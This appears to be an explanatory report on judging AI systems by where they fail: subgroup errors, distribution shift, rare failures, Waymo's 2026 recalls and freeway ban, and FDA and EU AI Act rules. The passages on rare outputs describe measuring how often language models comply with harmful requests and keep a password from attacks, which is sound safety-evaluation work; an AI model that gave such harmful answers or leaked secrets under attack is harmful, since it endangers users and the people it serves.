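The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 160 questions about linked tables, some of which needed a longer chain of lookups. The model got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong and 7.5% of the rest, and JANUS confirmed that pattern. The researchers also sampled questions from two public benchmarks. A search program called SliceLine found groups of questions with high error rates in both, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties the researchers had chosen to test.

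That result doesn't show that the model's errors on the benchmarks were evenly spread, because the samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with samples of this size, JANUS confirmed a real gap of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It confirmed gaps 80% of the time only when they were about 36 to 47 points. It also raised more false alarms than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many things at once, though using more decoys reduced them. For a buyer, using the second half of the data probably matters more than choosing between these two methods, since it lowered false alarms for both.

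B's gap on novel inputs is about 35 points, but a search of a small random sample would probably still miss it. In the simulations, half of the cases had the property being searched for, whereas 160 random inputs would include only about three novel ones. A buyer who suspects that a rare kind of input causes trouble has to collect more examples of it before searching.

### Worst-case subsamples

A buyer may care less about naming the weak group than about how bad performance could get if the mix changed. Minimax loss over nearby distributions answers a similar question, but it allows shifts of every kind, including some that make no sense for the buyer. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the evaluator limit the shift to particular variables:

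1. Choose variables whose distribution must stay the same, such as patients' age and whether they have the disease.
2. Choose variables that may shift, such as whether a doctor ordered a certain blood test.
3. Choose what proportion of the test cases to keep, say 40%.
4. Train a second model to predict the system's loss from these variables.
5. Among patients with the same fixed characteristics, keep the 40% with the highest predicted loss.
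6. Calculate the average loss on the cases kept, with a correction for errors in the second model.

They applied this to a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using data from 10,000 emergency patients at one hospital. Doctors there ordered a certain lab test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital in the same network with similar patients. In the first hospital's data, the worst 39% of cases had the same ordering rate as the second hospital, so the model's accuracy on those cases served as a forecast of its accuracy there. Its actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the forecast, within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but it is only one forecast for one pair of related hospitals.

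The evaluator should report results for several proportions of the worst inputs, because a supplier that reported only the worst 10% would make A and B look equally safe. On that 10%, which is the hard and novel inputs together, both systems have an error rate of 9%. On the worst 5%, A's rate is 10% and B's is 15.5%. On the worst 2%, A's is still 10%, while B's is 35%.

Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that a single dataset can't show how a model will perform in situations the dataset doesn't contain. They give the example of events that occur in an intensive care unit but never in an emergency department. If the first hospital had never ordered the lab test, no selection of its cases could have shown how the model performs when doctors order it.

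### How large a shift a system can withstand

For those calculations, the evaluator has to decide how large a shift to consider. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the question round. The evaluator states the highest average loss that would be acceptable and calculates the smallest shift that would push the system past it. They call the size of that shift the system's *stability*. If p is the share of inputs in each region on the test and q is the share after the shift, they measure its size by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

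size of shift = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + … + qₙ ln(qₙ/pₙ)

Suppose a hospital could accept an error rate of up to 3%. The smallest shift that takes B to 3% raises novel inputs from 2% to about 8% and has a size of 0.05. For A, the smallest such shift raises hard inputs from 8% to about 28% and has a size of 0.18. By this measure A is more than three times as stable, but the measure doesn't account for how likely each shift is. A hospital about to become a referral centre for difficult cases might reach 28% hard inputs before it reached 8% novel ones.

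Namkoong and colleagues tested the idea on three models that use US health survey data to predict whether someone has recently visited a doctor. They trained the models on 2015 data and set the limit at an error rate of about 44%.

| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability | In later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 | Got much worse |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 | Stayed steady |
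| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 | Stayed steady |

The least stable model was the one that got worse, although it had the lowest test error. It relied heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed over time. But the random forest held up just as well as logistic regression, even though its stability was much closer to the failing model's. Low stability can be a warning sign for a buyer, but small differences in stability probably mean little.

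This measure can only reweight inputs that are in the test. If a supplier tested B without any novel inputs, B's highest error rate in any region would be 2.5%. No reweighting could then raise its average error rate to 3%, and B would seem perfectly stable.

*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) goes a little beyond the test data by altering the inputs themselves as well as reweighting them. The evaluator sets a penalty for each type of change, and the method finds the combination with the lowest total penalty that pushes the loss past the limit. In the paper's tests on income data, a model trained to resist altered inputs was the most stable when the penalty for alteration was low, and a model trained to focus on its worst cases was the most stable when the penalty for reweighting was low. A supplier that reports one stability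 figure should therefore say which changes it allowed. Because the altered inputs start from real test cases, they show more about how a system handles a blurred scan than about how it handles an unfamiliar disease.

### Rare outputs

A language model may give a harmful answer to an ordinary question once in thousands of attempts, because it chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took one answer per request, as is usual in such tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both complied with 1.6% of requests. When they took 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

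Taking 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, and some failures are too rare to show up reliably even then. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which ordinary sampling can't practically measure. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion answers without a failure.

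Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to reduce the number of answers they need. They alter the model's internal state to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, divided by how likely the unsafe version was. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

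*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model and doesn't need a second version. It uses the model's internal state to judge which half-finished answers seem more likely to turn out badly, and shifts effort towards those. Buyers of a commercial chatbot usually can't see its internal state, so they would have to ask the supplier to run either method.

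### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast the worst input in a much larger deployment:

1. For each test question, estimate the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
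4. Fit a straight line and extend it to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of questions in the deployment.

The tests mainly used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and the Claude models tested are now old. When 900 questions were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all sizes of test and deployment. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

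The method assumes that the test and the deployment draw on the same distribution of questions. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of question. A kind that makes up one question in 10,000 will be absent from about 90% of random tests of 1,000 questions, but a deployment with a million questions will include about 100 of that kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out what this does to the forecast. They divide its error into three main parts:

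forecast − actual worst score ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds

Fitting a line to only a few high scores makes the forecast noisy, and with ten scores the noise tends to make it too high. The highest scores may also not lie on a straight line, which can push the forecast either way. Leaving a kind of input out of the test can only lower the forecast. If every test score comes from common kinds of input, the line describes how risk rises among those, but the worst inputs in use come from a missing kind with higher scores.

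On real user prompts marked as toxic, one study forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested.

If scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method can reliably predict rare failures from a small test, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the deployment results from the test results, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none. The training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks far less likely. In a second experiment, where an agent had to avoid traps in a maze, the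 error fell 14-fold.

If this works for larger systems, a supplier could make a system like B easier to judge from a small test. But the largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the training sets included the rare kinds of input that the tests lacked. Developers can't include kinds of input they haven't thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that training a model on a risk score can make the score less trustworthy, and recommend checking the result with measurements not used in training.

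### What no test can supply

A test can't show what share of inputs will be novel in use, because whoever builds the test chooses its inputs. The buyer has to count the novel inputs in a sample from real use, which takes little work because nobody needs to know the right answers. If 20 of 1,000 recent inputs are novel, the true share is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%, too wide a range to tell whether A or B is better. If 200 of 10,000 are novel, the range narrows to about 1.7% to 2.3%. When the share is that close to 2%, choosing the wrong system does little harm.

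The share counted from past inputs can change, for example when a hospital buys new equipment. Counting also covers only the kinds of input that someone has listed. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a partial remedy, which he credited to Alan Turing. Dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of inputs so far gives a rough estimate of the share of future inputs that will be of kinds not yet seen. If 40 combinations of attributes appear exactly once in a log of 10,000 scans, about 0.4% of future scans should have a combination that isn't in the log, as long as the mix of scans stays the same.

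This estimates how often new combinations will arrive, but not how often a system will fail on them. If A and B both met the 0.4% for the first time in use, either might get all of these cases right or all of them wrong, so these cases alone could change either system's average risk by up to 0.4 percentage points. The method also depends on which attributes the log records, so a new disease that looks ordinary on all of them will not count as a new kind.

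### Stress tests

Evaluators can build inputs that a random test would rarely or never contain. In *Predicting AI model behavior on unrepresented subgroups*, Burgon, Petrick and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration blended chest X-rays from a test set, three at a time, into new virtual images. They used these to examine models that predicted a patient's sex, race, age group or COVID status. Each model did about equally well on both possible answers in the ordinary test, but gave one answer more often on the virtual images. The age model, for example, more often predicted that the patient was in their sixties. When the researchers gave it real X-rays of patients in their fifties, a group it had no label for, it tended to put them in their sixties too.

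The poster is a demonstration on a task with no clinical use, and blends of existing X-rays won't contain the marks that a new scanner leaves. To test for those marks, someone has to borrow or simulate the scanner. Stress tests like these can show that a failure exists and roughly how often it occurs on the constructed inputs, but a buyer should weight the results before adding them to the average.

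### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the new system on live cases alongside its current one, and nobody acts on the new system's output. The hospital sees the real mix of inputs without putting patients at risk. If it runs A and B together, it also gets results for both on the same scans.

The hospital doesn't have to check every scan. When the answer is yes or no, the two systems disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. They would disagree on about 187 of 10,000 scans from the test mix if their errors are independent within each region. A radiologist who read only those scans would find all but five or six of each system's 99 errors. The errors missed would be those both systems make on the same scan, which are the most dangerous if the hospital plans to use the systems to check each other. To look for these, the radiologist should also read a random sample of the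 scans on which the systems agree, especially novel ones.

A silent trial can't show how staff will react to the system's advice. A trial in spring may also miss the cases that arrive in winter.

### Staged release and incident logs

In a staged release, the supplier starts with a few sites or users and expands only if the results are good. If the first stage handles 3,000 inputs without a serious failure, the rule of three implies that the rate of serious failures is probably below 0.1%. A second stage with 30,000 inputs could still produce up to about 30 serious failures, so the supplier should be ready to deal with that many before it expands.

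Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test, an early release to a limited group, can reduce the difference between test and deployment but can't account for changes over time. They suggest continuing to track the highest-risk inputs after release and updating the forecast as new ones arrive. The early stages of a release will also miss failures that depend on scale, such as Waymo's during the San Francisco power cut.

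Incident logs are the main way to learn about kinds of input that nobody had thought of. They are much weaker evidence about error rates, because people report only the failures they notice, and the logs usually omit how many inputs caused no trouble. Ten incidents involving one make of scanner could mean that the system often fails on its scans, or just that many people use that scanner. A supplier that also logs how many inputs of each kind the system receives can calculate error rates, but these will be too low if some failures go unreported. If few people use a system, an empty log is almost no evidence that it is reliable.

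### What a supplier should hand over

For each system, a buyer should ask the supplier for:

- the exact version tested, and a new set of results after any retraining, because of underspecification
- the attributes used to sort inputs into regions, all of them known before the system answers
- the number of training cases, test cases and errors in each region, so that the buyer can work out the margins of error
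- a list of the regions with no test cases
- the result on each individual test input, from a test set that competing suppliers also used, so that the buyer can count joint failures
- every property examined in a search for weak subgroups, including those that showed nothing, and the results on separate data for those that did
- the error rate on the worst 10%, 5% and 2% of cases, and the smallest shift that would push the average past the buyer's limit, with a note of which variables could change
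- for a language model, the estimated probability of serious failures over repeated answers, and a forecast for the expected number of users
- the stress tests that the system failed as well as those it passed
- records from silent trials and earlier releases, with dates, sites and the number of inputs of each kind
- the incident log, with the same counts for the period it covers

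## How regulators act on where a system fails

Unlike a buyer, a regulator can require a supplier to provide evidence about where its system fails, and can limit where the system operates until the supplier does. For example, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways in November 2026 because of how they behaved around roadworks, even though their average crash record is much better than that of human drivers.

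### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, estimates in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars had on average 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. The figure covers only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

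Robotaxi companies had to report even minor scrapes for most of that period, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the two comparable, the researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant reports, then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes, from several companies, a reasonable person would have reported. A crash that set off an airbag counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene did not. About 22% qualified, including 64 involving a driverless Waymo car, over about 50 million miles.

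At the human rate, there would have been about 200 such crashes, but there were 64. Because that count is small, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The researchers' judgement calls add some uncertainty, but only a very large error would reverse the result.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. The overall figure therefore depends on how many miles Waymo drove in each city, and a regulator in San Francisco has more reason to look at the 35% than at the overall figure.

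IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers but not with other robotaxi companies, because companies have to report their crashes but not their miles. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The researchers counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but could not calculate a crash rate for either. An authority choosing between two robotaxi operators could not use these data to compare even their average crash rates.

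Waymo's own study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), sorts crashes into 11 types to see where the reduction comes from. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than for human drivers, with a margin of error from 87% to 99%. Injury crashes were also significantly rarer in five other types: cyclist, motorcyclist, pedestrian, single-vehicle and secondary crashes. For the remaining five types, the study found no significant increase, which could mean that the cars are about as safe as people or that the sample was too small to tell.

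This is only weak confirmation of the IIHS result, because both studies use the same federal crash reports and Waymo's mileage for nearly the same period. The breakdown also groups crashes by how they happened, not by the conditions that led to them. Hitting a barrier in a work zone would probably count as a single-vehicle crash, the same as hitting a barrier anywhere else. A low rate for every crash type could therefore hide a high rate in one kind of place.

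### Freeway service began after the studies ended

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger operating domain for Waymo in Northern California on 21 November 2025, according to a map caption on the website of the CPUC, the state's utilities regulator. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system may operate.

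Both crash studies end before then. Their data may still include some freeway miles, since Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before taking the public there. But the 68% average is weak evidence of how the cars handle freeway work zones in regular service.

A newer study might not reveal the problem either. A single additional crash in a freeway work zone during the IIHS study period would have raised Waymo's total from 64 to 65 and lowered the reduction from 68% to 67.5%.

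### The recalls of 2026

American manufacturers that find a safety defect have to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and remedy it. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can carry out a recall by changing the software or restricting where the cars go.

The flooding recall began with an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April, detected the water, slowed down and drove on into it (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A novelty detector would not have helped, because the car had already noticed the hazard but responded badly. On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

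That restriction depended on knowing in advance where floods were likely. In May, flash floods caught several Waymo cars in Atlanta, and one had to be recovered, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo then paused its service in the city.

The next recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put new measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the work zone or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

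The 13 events fell on only three dates. All the cars ran similar software, so a layout that misled one was likely to mislead others that passed it. This is coincident failure among copies of one system, as in the San Francisco power cut, so the 13 events provide less information than 13 unrelated ones would.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June, according to the filing. Local news reports put the return in late July, perhaps because reporters counted from the return of public rides.

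The problem came back in the autumn. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the November filing lists eight more entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

On 19 November, Waymo filed one recall over closed lanes and another over intersections where a person directs traffic. The second followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

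| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | After the first fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Further violations |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Floods caught cars in Atlanta |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered work zones at speed | Eight more entries into closed lanes in October and early November |
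| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes | Three more entries on 9 November |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for hand signals | Update complete |

News reports give different vehicle counts mainly because they refer to different recalls. The count of 3,871 covers fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway trips, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging the June recall, confirms it. The figure of 4,488 appears to be the whole driverless fleet in November, including sixth-generation cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

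The school-bus recall described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* shows most clearly that an update doesn't prove a fault is gone. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had failed, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

The safety engineer Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the construction-zone events, like those involving school buses and floods before them, showed a quick fix followed by more incidents and a recall. He thinks a company that put safety first would have begun a serious investigation after the first event on 11 April. Waymo did restrict freeway driving after the April events, and it acted on the flooded road the same day, but the record supports Koopman's main complaint. A regulator should want to see a low error rate, measured after the fix, on the kind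 of input where the system failed.

### California's freeway restriction

The DMV banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from California freeways on 11 November after two recent incidents, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV concluded that driverless freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones where people were working.

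The DMV's spokesman told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions in response to the events of 18 May, so the department had already seen one round of fixes fail.

The order changes two permits, one for carrying passengers and one for testing without a driver. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that Waymo may still carry passengers on other streets. To return to freeways, the company must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has set no timetable.

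Waymo replied that the Route 101 events caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". It also paused freeway rides in its other markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin). The company has often cited its overall record, which it puts at 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

### How much the lack of collisions proves

Waymo's reply is accurate about the freeway events. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries in the 13 events from April and May, and Waymo reported none in the 11 that followed.

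By the rule of three, 24 entries without a collision are consistent with a true collision risk of up to about 12% per entry. The real limit is higher because many of the entries happened together. A one-in-eight chance of a crash at speed near people on foot would be alarming, and the record neither rules it out nor shows that the risk is anywhere near that high.

It is also hard to say how often the cars make this mistake. In May, Waymo told FOX Business that its cars pass through more than 10,000 construction zones a day. At that rate, they would have passed through about 380,000 between 11 April and 18 May, or roughly 29,000 for each of the 13 bad entries. But the count includes work zones on ordinary streets, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of that time. If 1% of the zones were on freeways, the error rate there would be about one in 300. The DMV would need the count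 for freeways alone to work out the actual rate.

The same count would help settle whether freeway work zones were new to Waymo's cars or familiar but hard. The cars had encountered freeways and work zones many times, but the combination may have been much rarer in training and testing. The November entries suggest that experience since the spring had not fixed the problem.

The DMV's finding and Waymo's average can both be true. Freeway work zones are a small part of all driving, so a car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still be dangerous in them. The overall record would be a good argument against banning robotaxis altogether, but it is a weak argument against restricting them on the roads where the failures happened.

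It would be fairer to compare robotaxis with human drivers in the same conditions. People drive into work zones too, sometimes while drunk or looking at a phone. According to NHTSA's report, Waymo's safety board made this kind of comparison when it considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Such a comparison can show whether a robotaxi adds to the danger in a particular place, though a regulator may reasonably be stricter about a fault that thousands of cars share and one update could remove.

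### Narrowing the operating domain

A licensing authority can approve a system, refuse it, or approve it only for certain conditions. The third choice suits a system that performs well on average but has a known failure region. Robotaxi permits already work this way. Waymo's cars are Level 4, meaning they drive without human supervision but only under certain conditions. California enlarged Waymo's approved operating domain in November 2025 and removed freeways from it a year later, but let the service continue on other streets.

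Narrowing the domain can also change which of two systems is better. Suppose a regulator bars both A and B, which tied on the full test mix, from novel inputs. On the remaining 98% of the mix, A errs on 0.91% of inputs and B on 0.30%. If the regulator instead bars them from familiar-but-hard inputs, A errs on 0.21% of the remaining inputs and B on 0.86%. A regulator willing to set limits should therefore compare the systems within the limits it is considering.

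Someone has to be able to recognise the excluded inputs before the system acts on them. Freeways are easy to recognise because they are on the map, but floods are harder, as Atlanta showed. An order that barred Waymo only from freeway work zones might have achieved little, since failing to recognise those zones was one of the suspected causes. The DMV had to bar the cars from a larger region that they could reliably avoid, which also ruled out a great deal of freeway driving that had caused no trouble.

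A restriction can stop a company from collecting the evidence it needs to get the restriction lifted. Waymo can still collect evidence under California's order because the order covers only driverless operation, and the company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. If Waymo records what the car was about to do whenever the specialist takes over, it can use those tests to estimate how often the software would have entered a closed lane. To show that this would happen in fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an error.

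### What a narrower domain costs

Excluding a region doesn't make its inputs disappear. Somebody or something else has to handle them:

change in average risk = (share of inputs excluded) × (error rate of the replacement − error rate of the system)

Barring B from novel scans lowers the average risk if the replacement errs on fewer than 35% of them. For A, the replacement would have to err on fewer than 5%.

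Some robotaxi riders will take the same service on slower streets, while others will drive themselves or take a taxi with a human driver. The size of the restriction's drawbacks depends on how many riders choose each option.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people crash 1.5 times per million freeway miles and robotaxis 0.5 times, not counting crashes in closed lanes. Suppose also that robotaxis enter closed lanes four times per million freeway miles, and that 12% of these entries end in a crash. Banning robotaxis from freeways would then prevent about 0.5 closed-lane crashes per million miles. If human drivers took over all those miles, the ban would cause one extra crash per million miles, so it would do more harm than good. If they took over only a fifth, it would cause 0.2 extra crashes and do more good than harm, as long as the trips moved to slower streets added little risk.

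The answer can reverse again when severity is taken into account. If a work-zone crash does five times as much harm as an ordinary one, because it can kill workers on foot, the ban prevents the equivalent of 2.4 ordinary crashes and is worthwhile even if every rider goes back to driving.

The IIHS average comes from before public freeway service began, so we can't use it to fill in the missing figures. Waymo's advantage on freeways could be larger or smaller than 68%. I still think the DMV's order was reasonable. The entries had continued after two rounds of fixes, other people's lives were at risk, and riders could still use the service on other streets. If the tests go well, the case for keeping the order will weaken, and the DMV should then weigh the crashes that human drivers cause while it remains in force.

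### US rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more detailed written rules on where a system fails than the agencies that oversee robotaxis do. For example, section 892.2090 of the federal device regulations covers software that helps doctors detect and diagnose disease on medical images. The software's test data must represent typical patients. Manufacturers may add cases only to get enough from important subsets, such as patients with other diseases or images made in a particular way, to report accuracy and a margin of error for each.

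The labelling must also describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor images or certain groups of patients. A hospital comparing A and B could learn a lot from these labels. But the rule covers only the patients and equipment the manufacturer intends the product for, so a manufacturer that leaves a make of scanner out of the intended use doesn't have to test on it.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, goes further. It recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment, where relevant. It also encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after release, including changes in the patients or data that could make the device less accurate. These are recommendations, and manufacturers can usually meet the law in some other way.

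After a device is released, its manufacturer must report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries the device may have caused. Like other incident logs, these reports lack counts of the cases that went well. The FDA can also order manufacturers of some higher-risk devices to study them after release, which could produce those counts.

A manufacturer that expects to retrain its program can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effect they could have. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan protects patients in a subgroup only if its tests cover that subgroup.

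The FDA can narrow a device's domain through its indications for use, which state the patients and purposes the device is for. It might clear B only for the makes of scanner the vendor tested it on. This limit is weaker than California's, since American doctors may generally use a legally sold device outside its indications. A hospital that wants to enforce the limit can have its software block scans from other makes.

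### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and many medical devices. Four of its articles concern where a system fails.

Article 9 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds that it sets beforehand. Both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be acceptable, so a provider can't comply just by reporting a good average.

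Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that state the expected level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups of people. B's instructions should include a warning about unfamiliar scanners if the vendor knows of the problem or could have foreseen it.

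Article 15 requires systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings. The article mentions backup systems as one way to achieve this, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the backup fails on the same inputs as the main system.

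Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after release, and to use these data to check whether the system still meets the requirements. This monitoring could reveal a change in the mix of inputs if the plan includes counting them by kind.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it should follow the same timetable. A hospital that chooses a scan-reading program in December 2026 can't yet rely on the Act for this information, although the EU's rules on medical devices already apply.

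The four articles don't apply directly to robotaxis. The EU approves vehicles under separate legislation, and the AI Act only requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation.

### Choosing between systems with equal averages

None of these rules covers how an authority should choose between two systems with the same average. The DMV and NHTSA judge whether one company's cars are safe enough. Under the AI Act, each provider must show that its own system meets the requirements, but need not compare it with a competitor's.

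The FDA's most common route to market, the 510(k) procedure, does involve a comparison, because the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the old one and must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Suppose A is already on sale and B's vendor names it as the comparison. B's 35% error rate on novel scans, compared with 5% for A, would be a good reason for the FDA to ask for more evidence or to limit B's indications. But the procedure decides whether B may be sold, and A stays on the market either way.

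The AI Act's requirement that each hazard be acceptable comes closest to a rule about failure regions, but its effect depends on how an authority measures a hazard. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An authority could measure probability as the error rate on each kind of scan. B's highest rate is 35%, on novel scans, and A's is 10%, on hard scans, so only A would meet a limit of 20%. Another authority might count errors across all scans. Per 10,000 scans, A makes 80 errors on hard ones and B makes 70 on novel ones, so only B would meet a limit of 75.

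The second way of counting also requires a forecast of how many inputs will be novel, which the authority may not have. Under the Act, the provider sets the thresholds, subject to technical standards and, for some systems, review by an outside assessor. Two careful providers could use different measures and both comply. If A and B both meet the requirements, both can go on sale, and each hospital has to choose between them.
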